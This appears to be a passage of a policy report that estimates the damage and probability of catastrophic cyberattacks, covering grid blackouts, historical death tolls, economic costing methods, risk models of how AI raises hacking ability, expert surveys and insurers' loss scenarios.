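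The coordination might also be easier than van der Merwe thinks if many sites share the same equipment. The hackers behind the Polish attack partly automated it, and many of the farms used the same kinds of controller. Batteries International reports a claim by Centrii, a security company, that hackers could destabilise the Texas grid by taking over about 1,500 of the battery units that support it, or 5.4% of the total. This might take only a small number of break-ins if one company manages many of the batteries remotely. Centrii sells assessments of this kind of risk, so its claim needs independent checking.

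### Why use $10 billion as the threshold?

Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that let unskilled people coordinate hundreds of expert attacks would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. A developer who waited for evidence of this ability before adding safeguards would therefore act too late. He finds it unclear how much AI would add to the risk from the most capable states, which may already be able to carry out such an attack.

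The argument is convincing as long as developers watch for those other risks and act on them. It is weaker for second-tier states, which might need AI for only part of the work. A model could make their attack possible before it becomes dangerous in unskilled hands.

He suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage may be more useful thresholds, because they look qualitatively easier. At his cost per person, that corresponds to about 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day. A one-day blackout might need only the cascade, without the week of interference afterwards. The accidental blackout of 2003 was about that large. But even an attack of this size would be roughly a thousand times larger than the 2015 attack on Ukraine.

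Centrii's Texas scenario falls in this range. The company estimates that the attack would cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage and affect up to 30 million people. At van der Merwe's rate, a Texas blackout would have to last about three days to reach the lower figure and about 15 to reach the higher one. Centrii estimates that bringing the batteries up to a recognised security standard would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion. Using the lower damage figure, a $2 billion upgrade would pay for itself if it prevented an attack that otherwise had a one-in-six chance of happening over the life of the batteries.

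### Would a government do it?

In February 2024 US agencies warned that a Chinese hacking group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The targets had little value for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt this infrastructure in a crisis or war. China denies responsibility.

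Access of this kind would save an attacker some preparation, but it would not by itself give them control of the equipment. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, March 2026) reported that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. Outsiders can't tell how many utilities Volt Typhoon could shut down.

Van der Merwe thinks fear of retaliation or escalation significantly constrains leading states outside an active conflict. Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, made the same point to Axios and added that America might not limit its response to cyberspace. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says cyberattacks that cause physical damage are rare because they count as acts of war and bring a full military response.

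The attack on Poland is a counterexample to that stronger claim, because it damaged industrial equipment in a NATO country at peace and no military response followed. CERT Polska linked the attackers to a group known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, while Dragos' *ELECTRUM* attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to the group that attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016. Western governments have tied both groups to Russian intelligence. SecurityWeek reported that Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, told the Associated Press he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country.

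One such attack shows that deterrence doesn't prevent every attempt, especially when the attacker expects limited damage. It is much weaker evidence that deterrence would fail to prevent a blackout of 100 million people, because the victim would be under far more pressure to retaliate. Accidents are a separate danger. The experts who spoke to Axios tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack, and hackers who keep access to a grid for years have many chances to break something they only meant to watch.

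The threat of a military response deters a country less once it is already at war. But in a war over Taiwan, China would have more reason to black out the areas around American ports and bases than the whole United States, so the most likely wartime attack is probably much smaller than the one in van der Merwe's scenario.

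## How reliable are estimates of what a long blackout would do?

Estimates of the harm from a blackout are fairly good for outages of about a day, rough for a week and mostly guesswork beyond a month. The most quoted estimate is that up to 90% of Americans could die within a year of a national grid collapse. It goes back to an exchange in Congress about a novel, and nobody has published a calculation behind it. Hurricane Maria caused the longest large blackout in recent American history when it struck Puerto Rico in 2017. The most widely accepted estimate is that the storm and the blackout together killed about one in 1,100 residents.

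### Where the 90% claim comes from

The claim was originally a prediction about nuclear weapons, not hackers. A nuclear explosion high above a country produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power equipment over a huge area. Congress set up a commission to study this threat, and its chairman, William Graham, testified in July 2008.

Roscoe Bartlett, the congressman who had done most to promote the issue, told Graham about a novel, *One Second After*, in which a pulse shuts down the country's infrastructure and 90% of the population is dead a year later. He asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range," according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He admitted that nobody had experience of such a loss. His only argument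 was that the remaining 10% would be 30 million people, probably about as many as could survive in a basically rural economy.

Figures in the EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures*, the report Graham was presenting that day, undermine this argument. About 30 million Americans lived on farms in 1900, but the whole population was 76 million, fed from almost as much farmland as the country has now. Even 76 million isn't an upper limit, because the United States exported food in 1900 and its population was still growing quickly. Modern Americans have fewer farming skills and far fewer horses, but they have better seeds and a large grain surplus.

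Later speakers treated Graham's answer as a research finding. In *Electromagnetic Pulse* (2014), Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked on the commission's staff, told a House subcommittee that a solar storm or a nuclear EMP attack "could kill 9 of 10 Americans". Power Magazine reported that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told senators the 2008 report contained two estimates, that either two-thirds or 90% of the population would die within a year or so. The report's preface says only that "many people may ultimately die". William Forstchen repeated the 90% figure in a 2025 interview and credited it to the commission, according to AllSides' *Author* (2025), but the commission's chairman had endorsed that figure when asked about Forstchen's own novel, *One Second After*.

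*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a peer-reviewed survey of the evidence, found no published model for the claim and couldn't trace it to a primary source. It also says the commission's chairman gave no estimate of deaths, which overlooks his answer to Bartlett. The survey traced another famous figure, $1 trillion to $2 trillion in damage from a severe solar storm, to one consultant's workshop presentation.

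The EMP Commission's members didn't agree on a number. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes one member, Lowell Wood, who gave the commission's estimate of deaths from a blackout of more than a year as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", then added that most Americans would die. The commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) warned that a long blackout could kill "a large fraction of the American people", again by comparison with the population of the 1800s. Johns Hopkins APL (2022) lists the members' expertise as EMP physics, energy, telecommunications and defence, but not farming or public health.

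Even if the 90% figure were right for an EMP attack, it wouldn't apply to a cyberattack. In Bartlett's scenario, the pulse destroys telephones, vehicles and the grid's control computers along with its large transformers, so the country loses both its power and the means to repair the grid. Hackers who blacked out the grid would leave most lorries, radios and diesel generators working. Experts also disagree about what a pulse would do to the grid. A 1991 study found that it would cause little damage, a 2010 study found that one explosion would collapse the entire system, and a 2017 study funded by the electricity industry found that it would damage only a few transformers.

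### How many people have real blackouts killed?

| Blackout | Who lost power | Official or reported count | Estimated excess deaths | Other dangers at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | 8 million people for up to about 29 hours | 6 | About 90 | Summer heat |
| Texas, February 2021 | More than 4 million homes and businesses, some for over three days | 246 | About 700 | Severe cold, icy roads |
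| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | All 3.3 million people, some for most of a year | 64 | 1,139 to 4,645 | Hurricane damage to houses, roads and clinics |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Nearly everyone on the mainland, for up to a day | At least 8 | No settled figure | Few, in mild spring weather |

The New York figure is the most reliable measurement. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the number expected for that season and temperature, and found 28% more. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the extra deaths were from illness. Officials had linked only six deaths to the blackout because a heart attack during a blackout looks like any other heart attack. Most of the reported deaths in Spain and Portugal also had an obvious cause, such as generator fumes, a candle fire or a breathing machine that stopped.

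In Texas, the cold and the blackout often killed people together. The state attributed 161 of its 246 deaths to exposure to cold, and many of those people were in homes that had lost their heating. Neither cause alone would have killed them, so their deaths can't sensibly be assigned to just one. It is more useful to estimate how many people would have died in the same weather with the power on. That number probably includes most of the 22 deaths in traffic accidents but excludes most of the 19 from carbon monoxide, since people were using generators, grills and cars to keep warm. The estimate of 700 deaths, with a range of 426 to 978, comes from a statistical analysis by BuzzFeed News. It has the same problem because cold weather also kills people in ordinary winters.

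The counts for Puerto Rico differ because researchers used different methods:

- The government's first count of 64 included only deaths that officials had individually certified as due to the hurricane.
- A team from Harvard and other institutions surveyed 3,299 households and calculated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. The survey found only 38 deaths after the storm, so the margin of error ran from 793 to 8,498.
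- Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard compared death records with earlier years and got 1,139.
- A George Washington University team also used death records, but allowed for the roughly 8% of the population that left the island. Fewer people should have meant fewer deaths, so the same records implied a larger excess of 2,975 by February 2018. The government adopted this figure.

The last estimate is the most convincing, because it uses complete records and corrects for a large known error. Nobody has worked out how many of the 2,975 people would have lived if the storm had not cut the power. In the household survey, families blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care, but blocked roads and closed clinics caused some of those delays.

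Puerto Rico is still the best available test of the 90% claim. Many people there had no electricity for months, and the death rate rose by about 22%. Less than 0.1% of the population died as a result, about a thousandth of what the claim would suggest. But the mainland sent fuel, food and repair crews, and more than 250,000 people moved away. If the whole country lost power at once, there would be much less help, and people would have no nearby place with power to move to.

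New York's death rate also gives a rough idea of the toll from the blackout in GovAI's $100 billion scenario. About 25 in every million Americans die on an ordinary day, so 100 million people would normally have about 17,500 deaths in a week. A 28% increase would add about 4,900. That would be a catastrophe by any of the definitions in use, even if no one starved and society didn't collapse. But this estimate assumes that the danger stays the same all week. Later days could be more dangerous as generators run out of fuel, or less dangerous as rescuers move the most vulnerable people.

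### What happens after the first few days?

For a 2011 report, the German parliament's technology assessment office assumed a blackout of at least two weeks across several German states and asked experts on water, food, health care, transport and other services how long each could continue. The report concluded that after a few days the authorities could not supply everyone with essentials, and that the collapse of society could hardly be prevented. It didn't estimate how many people would die.

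The study's account of individual services is useful because engineers know how long batteries and fuel tanks last. Its prediction of social collapse is much less certain. Puerto Rico went without power for far longer than two weeks and didn't collapse, though it had outside help that a large part of Germany might not get.

The hardest part is predicting how one failure leads to another. In 2018 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of senior executives and officials that advises the president, studied an outage "beyond modern experience". In a summary of the council's findings, Skinner notes that a hospital that got its power back first might still have to stay closed for lack of water and sewerage. The council acknowledged that people don't yet understand well how sectors depend on each other or how long each could run without electricity, and it recommended regional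 exercises to find out. This uncertainty should lower confidence in any precise timetable for a collapse, including the German one.

Communications may be the most serious of these dependencies. *The consequences of large scale blackouts* points out that engineers need communications to restart the grid, while the communications network needs power. In the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, operators restored power before this became a crisis. If attackers kept the grid down for a week, many of the network's backup batteries and generators would have failed by the time engineers tried to restart the grid.

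Food takes longer to run out. American supermarkets hold enough for one to three days, and regional warehouses hold about a month's supply, according to the EMP Commission's 2008 report. The warehouse food reaches people only if lorries can get fuel and drivers know where to go.

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, built the kind of model that the 90% claim lacks. It simulates how the grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce affect one another and the food supply. They checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, then simulated two attacks on the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, but engineers can restore it within weeks or months. People would eat much less, though there would probably be enough calories for everyone if food were shared fairly. In the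 second, an EMP attack, famine could follow if recovery took a year.

Assuming that food would be shared fairly is a very large assumption, because famines have often occurred in countries that had enough food. The Venezuelan blackouts were also far shorter than a year. The model is therefore better evidence that a blackout of a few weeks needn't cause famine than that a year-long one would cause it.

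*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concludes, more optimistically, that farming without industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over, even if electricity failed worldwide. This is a good reply to Graham's argument about a rural economy, but it concerns how much food people could grow in principle. They would still have to organise the switch to this kind of farming before stored food ran out.

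### What did "Business Blackout" assume?

The best-known estimate of what a cyberattack on the grid would cost comes from *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by Lloyd's and Cambridge. In its scenario, hackers damage generators and black out 93 million people. About half of the area has power back within three days, but parts of New York City have none for up to two weeks. The report also describes two versions that are more severe.

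| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90% of the region has power | Equivalent days of total blackout | Direct losses | GDP lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.78 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Longer | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.08 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.83 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

A day on which half the region has power counts as half an equivalent day. Direct losses in all three versions come to $16.1 billion per equivalent day, or about $173 per person. That is close to the $143 implied by GovAI, so the two studies give similar estimates of how large a blackout would have to be to cause $100 billion in direct losses. They appear to conflict because the $243 billion headline figure also includes losses that continue for years after the power returns.

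Those later losses rest on much weaker evidence. The Cambridge team assumed that the affected region would lose all its exports and half its consumption and labour productivity during the outage. It entered these shocks into a model of the whole economy, along with a fall in confidence of 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the version. The estimated losses are about four times the direct losses. The confidence figures are assumptions, since no modern economy has been through such a blackout.

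The 2003 blackout gives some support to the direct figure. The official investigation cited estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, or roughly $100 to $250 per person affected. About 40 million people there lost power, most of them for less than two days, though the outage lasted four days in some places. The Iberian blackout seems to have cost less. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost at €1.6 billion, a little over a third of what the country produces in a day.

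The Lloyd's scenario also includes riots, looting and growing social unrest. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several past blackouts and found no significant unrest. New York's 1977 blackout, when looters and arsonists damaged more than a thousand shops, is a well-known exception, but the city stayed mostly calm in 2003. Including unrest was still reasonable, because Lloyd's describes the scenario as a stress test, not a prediction.

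### How do economists price a blackout?

The simplest method multiplies the missing electricity by the value of lost load, which is what customers lose for each kilowatt-hour they don't receive. Economists estimate this value by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by dividing a business's output by the electricity it uses. Lloyd's used a version of this method to estimate direct losses, which come to about $6.20 per kilowatt-hour. It also cites studies that put the value for industrial customers at $10 to $50.

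Take a blackout that affects 10 million people for a week. The Lloyd's figures imply that people and businesses in the region use about 28 kilowatt-hours per person per day, so the missing electricity is 10 million × 28 × 7, or 1.96 billion kilowatt-hours. The cost depends almost entirely on the price:

- At $6.20 per kilowatt-hour, it is $12 billion.
- At $10 to $15, the range that Stix and colleagues used for their grid scenario, it is $20 billion to $29 billion.
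- At $50, the top of the range for industry, it is $98 billion.

Ten million Americans produce about $17 billion in a week, so the two higher prices imply that the blackout costs more than everything the region would have produced in that time. Spoiled goods and broken equipment could push losses above that level, but probably not to six times as much. The high prices come from short outages. Lloyd's cites an estimate that interruptions of five minutes or less cause 67% of the cost of American power cuts in a normal year. A brief cut can ruin a batch of microchips, but that loss doesn't recur on the second day of a long blackout.

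An input-output model also counts the losses of businesses that still have power. It uses a table of how much each industry buys from the others. Suppose the blackout directly stops $10 billion of production, and that businesses spend 30 cents on supplies for every dollar they produce. Their suppliers lose $3 billion in sales, the suppliers' suppliers lose $0.9 billion, and so on. The total is $10 billion ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about $14.3 billion. With many industries, the same calculation is x = (I − A)⁻¹f, where f is the lost final sales, A is the table of purchases per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix and x is the total lost output.

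In this basic form, the model counts some goods twice, once when the supplier sells them and again as part of the finished product. It also assumes that nobody uses stockpiles, finds another supplier or catches up later, so it tends to exaggerate the cost of a short outage. But it traces losses only from customers back to suppliers, so if the blackout stops the only factory that makes an essential part, the businesses that need the part may lose far more than the model predicts.

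A seven-day blackout may cost much more than seven times as much as a one-day blackout, partly because stocks run out. A car plant outside the region with three days' supply of parts could keep running through a two-day blackout, but a seven-day blackout would stop it for four days. Backup fuel similarly delays disruption at hospitals and phone masts. Other losses, such as spoiled frozen food, occur early and only once. The cost per day could therefore fall at first and rise later, and nobody knows when it would start to rise. Lloyd's says that each extra day adds less to direct losses than the one before, but its own figures increase in exact proportion to the length of the outage.

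Economists have plenty of data on outages of minutes or hours and a few good cases of one or two days. For outages of weeks or months, they have mainly Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, which also wrecked houses, roads and factories. The usual estimate of $90 billion for Maria's damage includes all of that, so it can't be used as the cost of the blackout alone.

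## How do risk models turn AI hacking ability into expected losses?

Risk models estimate how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, then multiply the two. Halstead and Righetti applied this method to worms that destroy data. They concluded that if AI let many lone hackers develop elite exploits, expected losses would plausibly rise by billions of dollars a year. It is convincing that losses would rise, but the amount depends on a few judgements about which attackers would be willing to launch such an attack, and survey respondents disagreed widely about these.

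### How the worm model works

Halstead and Righetti estimate three things for each of their five tiers of attacker:

- Capability is the probability that an attacker in the tier could build such a worm within a year. They split it into developing an elite exploit and doing the rest of the work.
- Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in the tier would release the worm if able to.
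- Damage is what the worm would cost.

The table gives their median estimates, assuming AI stops improving. The last column is the product of the three percentages before it.

| Attacker | Number | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Lone professional | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
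| Group of about ten, such as a criminal gang | 100 to 1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Second-tier state | 10 to 50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.32% |
| Top-tier state | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.85% |

The estimates of attackers' willingness are based on very few past cases. Lone hackers released between four and nine deliberately destructive worms from 1998 to 2005, so Halstead and Righetti are confident that someone would do it again. Gangs have been more careful. The Ukrainian gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million machines but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had attracted too much attention. The figure for top-tier states comes mainly from one case in about 26 years, NotPetya.

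Two tiers might attack in the same year, so adding up the last column would count some years twice. Halstead and Righetti instead multiply the chances that each tier does not attack, and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (1 × 0.99993 × 0.9992 × 0.9868 × 0.9715) = 0.042

That is a 4.2% chance of an attack each year. They think a worm released today would cause $10 billion to $150 billion in damage, so the expected loss is $0.4 billion to $6.3 billion a year. Their published results differ somewhat from this calculation, which uses medians, because they come from simulations that draw from the whole range of each estimate.

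The historical rate is higher than the formula's estimate. Two worms have done at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, a rate of about 13% a year. One possible reason is that the attackers in 2017 used exploits that others had developed and leaked, and the formula has no term for leaks.

AI mainly changes the numbers in the column for elite exploits. For example, if 25% of lone professionals could develop them instead of 0.1%, that tier's yearly chance of an attack would rise to 1.7% and the total to 5.8%. Expected losses would grow by between $0.2 billion and $2.4 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti estimate a larger increase, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion, and much of that probably comes from AI also helping with the rest of the worm or helping the other tiers.

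The model has no separate factor for the number of attackers, and Halstead and Righetti write that it perhaps should have. They treat everyone in a tier as equally capable, so the 8% for lone professionals means an 8% chance that all of them could do the rest of the work and a 92% chance that none could. If instead 8% of them could, then of the 2,500 to 25,000 people with elite exploits (a quarter of the tier), 200 to 2,000 could finish a worm. If one in a thousand of those wanted to release it, the chance that at least one would is between 18% and 86%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the example shows that a choice about the model's structure can matter more than any of its estimates.

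### Are elite exploits the bottleneck?

The model concentrates on elite exploits because of WannaCry and NotPetya, the 2017 attacks that were the only major worms since 2009. North Korea and Russia launched them using National Security Agency exploits, within eleven weeks of the Shadow Brokers leaking those exploits. Agency analysts had reportedly spent nearly a year on the main exploit, whereas criminals charge about $1,000 for the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes data.

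Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one and usually sell it to a government. If thousands of lone hackers could develop them, the price would collapse. Halstead and Righetti also looked for elite exploits that attackers had used since 2020. They found about nine, five of them in 2025, and attributed none to hobbyists or ordinary lone hackers.

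However, the leaked exploits were available to everyone. Many lone hackers presumably wanted to cause havoc, but only states turned the exploits into destructive worms in the few months before most people had installed Microsoft's patch. An unknown developer released a worm called EternalRocks, which used seven of the leaked tools, but it destroyed nothing and the developer withdrew it after the press noticed. Even North Korea's state hackers made many errors in WannaCry. The leak is therefore good evidence that the 2017 worms needed elite exploits, but weaker evidence that lone hackers lack only an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti accept that the work beyond the exploit could stop less skilled attackers. They also point out that an AI good at writing exploits would probably be good at writing worms, which seems right, since both are programming.

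Russia could probably have developed its own elite exploits in 2017, but it may have preferred to save them for spying and used the leaked ones because a patch was about to make them useless. If so, the leak increased Russia's willingness to attack more than its ability. AI could have the same effect by making exploits so plentiful that a state would not mind wasting one.

Reviewers of the GovAI report suggested that attackers might not need an elite exploit, because a worm could combine several weaker exploits, spread through popular websites, or rewrite its own code to get past defences. If they are right, a developer who tests only for elite exploits could miss a danger that emerges earlier.

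### How much worse could the 2017 worms have been?

Seven hours into the WannaCry attack, Marcus Hutchins stopped most of the damage by registering a gibberish web address for a small fee. Each copy of the worm checked whether that address was live, and if it was, the copy didn't encrypt anything. Nobody knows why the worm's makers included the check. Hutchins thinks they may have released the worm by accident before it was finished.

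Until then, the number of infected machines had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti extended that growth, on the assumptions that no machine had the patch and that each infection cost the same as before:

| Extra hours of spread | Machines infected | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (what happened) | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
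| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

By this calculation, WannaCry's damage would have passed $100 billion after just under seven more hours of spreading. But Halstead and Righetti consider the higher figures unrealistic. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect, and defenders disconnect networks once they notice it. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company may have to close when a tenth of its computers fail, so losing the rest adds less damage.

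The GovAI report roughly estimates, in two ways, what NotPetya would have cost if it had spread worldwide instead of mainly in Ukraine. If it had cost every country 0.5% of GDP, as Ukraine's finance minister claimed it cost his, the total would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, the share a Ukrainian official said it destroyed in Ukraine, replacing them at $500 each would have cost $50 billion. (The report prints $25 billion, which doesn't match its inputs.) The second estimate leaves out lost business, and both depend on unverified claims by officials.

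Halstead and Righetti's conclusion of about $100 billion therefore relies heavily on scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019, in which a global ransomware worm costs $85 billion to $193 billion. They take these scenarios to show that losses could approach $100 billion but not go much higher, although two of the three cost more than $150 billion. A fair summary of the evidence would be losses of about $100 billion, give or take a factor of three.

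The cost per machine is one of the largest uncertainties. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $17,000 for NotPetya, while the Lloyd's scenarios imply about $2,600. At the lower figure, destroying the data on the 8.5 million computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed would cost about $22 billion, and an attacker would need to disable about 38 million computers to do $100 billion in damage. The ILOVEYOU email worm reached about 50 million computers in 2000, but spam filters now stop most worms of that kind. Microsoft said no Windows 10 user was known to have caught WannaCry, and security software has improved since then. A worst-case worm would have to be more sophisticated today than in 2017, so Halstead and Righetti treat the old worst cases as close to the limit of what is feasible.

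### What did the survey find?

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. Some were cybersecurity experts, chosen largely because they were easy to reach. The others were superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In July and August 2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters replied. In a second wave in December and January, 4 experts and 13 superforecasters replied.

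The first wave estimated the risk in 2026 with and without a hypothetical advance in AI. With that advance, a quarter of lone professionals could use a publicly downloadable model with no safeguards to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion in damage, without the advance | About 12% | About 5% |
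| The same, with the advance | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms, without the advance | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the advance | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups thought the advance would roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion worm. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the total estimates of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible, because worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. The estimated increase is more believable, because someone who is too pessimistic about worms in general may still judge correctly how much AI would add to the risk.

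The small chance of extreme damage probably explains part of that gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026. That alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. Nobody has the data to tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, so the estimate of expected damage could easily be off by several billion dollars.

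Questions in the second wave covered capability and willingness, and the answers varied widely. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that any criminal gang or similar group would be willing at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. For top-tier states, the figures were 3%, 35% and 5%, in the same order. Some experts thought second-tier states had a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop elite exploits, while others said more than 50%.

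With the experts' medians in place of Halstead and Righetti's, the same formula gives a 38% yearly chance of an attack instead of 4.2%. With the superforecasters' medians, it gives 26%. The highest estimate is nine times the lowest, so Halstead and Righetti are being generous when they describe the three groups as broadly agreeing on the order of magnitude. The experts' 38% also fits poorly with the 12% from the first wave, even allowing for the higher damage threshold in that question. The second wave had only four experts, so one or two unusual answers could explain much of the mismatch.

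The survey also asked when AI would reach the hypothetical level. The GovAI report's summary gives a median of 2029 for superforecasters and 2031 for experts, though a later chapter gives 2030 and 2032. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates look too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of browser flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. None of Mythos Preview's published exploits met every condition for an elite exploit. Expert teams with large budgets used the model to produce them, so they don't show what a lone hacker could do with it.

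### How do SaferAI's models differ?

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, built nine models of more ordinary attacks, including phishing, data theft, ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). Each model combines the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. This avoids GovAI's difficulty with the number of attackers.

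Risk models estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps that must all work. If an attack has five independent steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, so a modest improvement at every step nearly doubles the chance of success.

Two benchmarks connect these estimates to AI. Cybench has 40 problems from hacking contests, which Murray and colleagues rank by how long the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from bug bounty programs, which reward people for reporting them. Estimators judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a task of a given difficulty. Unlike with GovAI's single hypothetical case, a developer can then enter a new model's scores and get an updated loss estimate without running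 another survey. But neither benchmark tests how well an AI deceives people, which matters a lot for phishing.

Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgements for one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the comparison with human experts, the language models' probabilities were close to the humans', but they often predicted smaller increases in the number of attackers and attempts and in the damage. Their estimates of total risk fell further below the humans' as the tasks got harder. If the humans were right, the results are too low for the most capable AI.

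In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased the expected loss, and the loss rose significantly again if AI could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The best AI scores they cite are about 60% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. AI has since improved so much at hacking that their estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task are probably more relevant now.

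### What do the models leave out?

Both approaches become less reliable when their factors depend on one another. Halstead and Righetti combine the tiers as if each acted independently, but one leak or one freely downloadable model could help several tiers at once. Years with no attack and years with several attacks would then both be more common than the formula implies. Halstead and Righetti also use the same range of damage for every attacker. Russia tried to limit NotPetya mostly to Ukraine, while a lone hacker who wanted chaos would have no reason to limit the damage. If AI mainly adds attackers of that kind, it would increase both the number of attacks and the damage per attack, but the model would account for only the increase in number.

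The same problem affects attacks with several steps. If an attack has five steps that each work 80% of the time, all five succeed 33% of the time when the steps are independent. That rises to as much as 80% when a single factor, such as whether the victim has competent security staff, decides all five.

Halstead and Righetti discuss defenders' use of AI at length, but their formula for the effect of AI assumes that defenders gain nothing from it. They expect a new model to increase the risk for between two weeks and three months, because AI speeds up the writing of exploits and patches more than the installation of patches. After 6 to 12 months, defenders could start to benefit from new software that its makers had checked with AI before release. Halstead and Righetti think users install 90% of patches for widely used software within three months. Healey's average for organisations is much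 longer, at 243 days. If that is closer to the truth for the machines that matter, the period of increased risk would last longer.

One way to shorten that period is to give selected defenders the model four months before the public can download it. The median survey respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk, but several respondents doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many flaws. Respondents also expected safeguards on a commercial model to work better against lone hackers than against states, which might steal the model and remove the safeguards.

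Neither approach gives a probability for a catastrophic attack, but GovAI's figures allow a rough estimate. If damage from worms follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 5% of worms doing less than $10 billion and 5% doing more than $150 billion, about one worm in eight would do more than $100 billion. Multiplying that by Halstead and Righetti's 4.2% yearly chance of a worm gives about 0.5% a year. Using the surveyed experts' medians instead gives nearly 5%. Both estimates assume no further progress in AI.

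SaferAI's models can't estimate the chance of a catastrophic attack, because none of the nine covers a worm that spreads across thousands of organisations. They add up the expected losses from many separate attacks, so the yearly total could pass $100 billion without any single attack being catastrophic. Murray and colleagues would need a tenth model to estimate that chance, in which one attack reaches many victims through shared software or a shared supplier.

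## What do insurers' loss scenarios and prices tell us?

Insurers kept cutting the price of cyber insurance in 2026, even as AI became much better at hacking. This is only weak evidence that a catastrophic attack is unlikely, because most policies cap what the insurer pays and exclude wars and power grid failures. Insurers' published scenarios include attacks with losses in the trillions, but the probabilities attached to them have little basis. Cyber catastrophe bonds come closer to a forecast. The modelled odds behind the largest one are consistent with a yearly chance of about 1% for an attack that causes $100 billion in damage, but only under rough assumptions about how much of the damage insurers would pay for.

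### How does an insurer build a scenario?

Insurers call the danger of a systemic event "accumulation risk", because claims from many customers add up at once. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum work for CyberCube, which sells models of cyber losses to insurers. Their paper *AI Catastrophe Risk* divides a systemic event into four parts: an attacker, a method, a shared technology whose failure hurts everyone who uses it, and the resulting losses. Modellers calculate the losses from estimates of how many businesses depend on the shared technology, how long it stays down and what each business loses per day.

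Suppose an attack disables a cloud provider for three days, and 20,000 businesses that depend on it each lose $250,000 a day. The total loss is 20,000 × 3 × $250,000, or $15 billion. Suppose also that 5,000 of them are insured against this loss, under policies that pay nothing for the first 12 hours. The insurers then pay 5,000 × 2.5 × $250,000, or about $3.1 billion. A headline about the attack could use either figure, so readers need to know whether it covers all the businesses' losses or only the insurers' payments.

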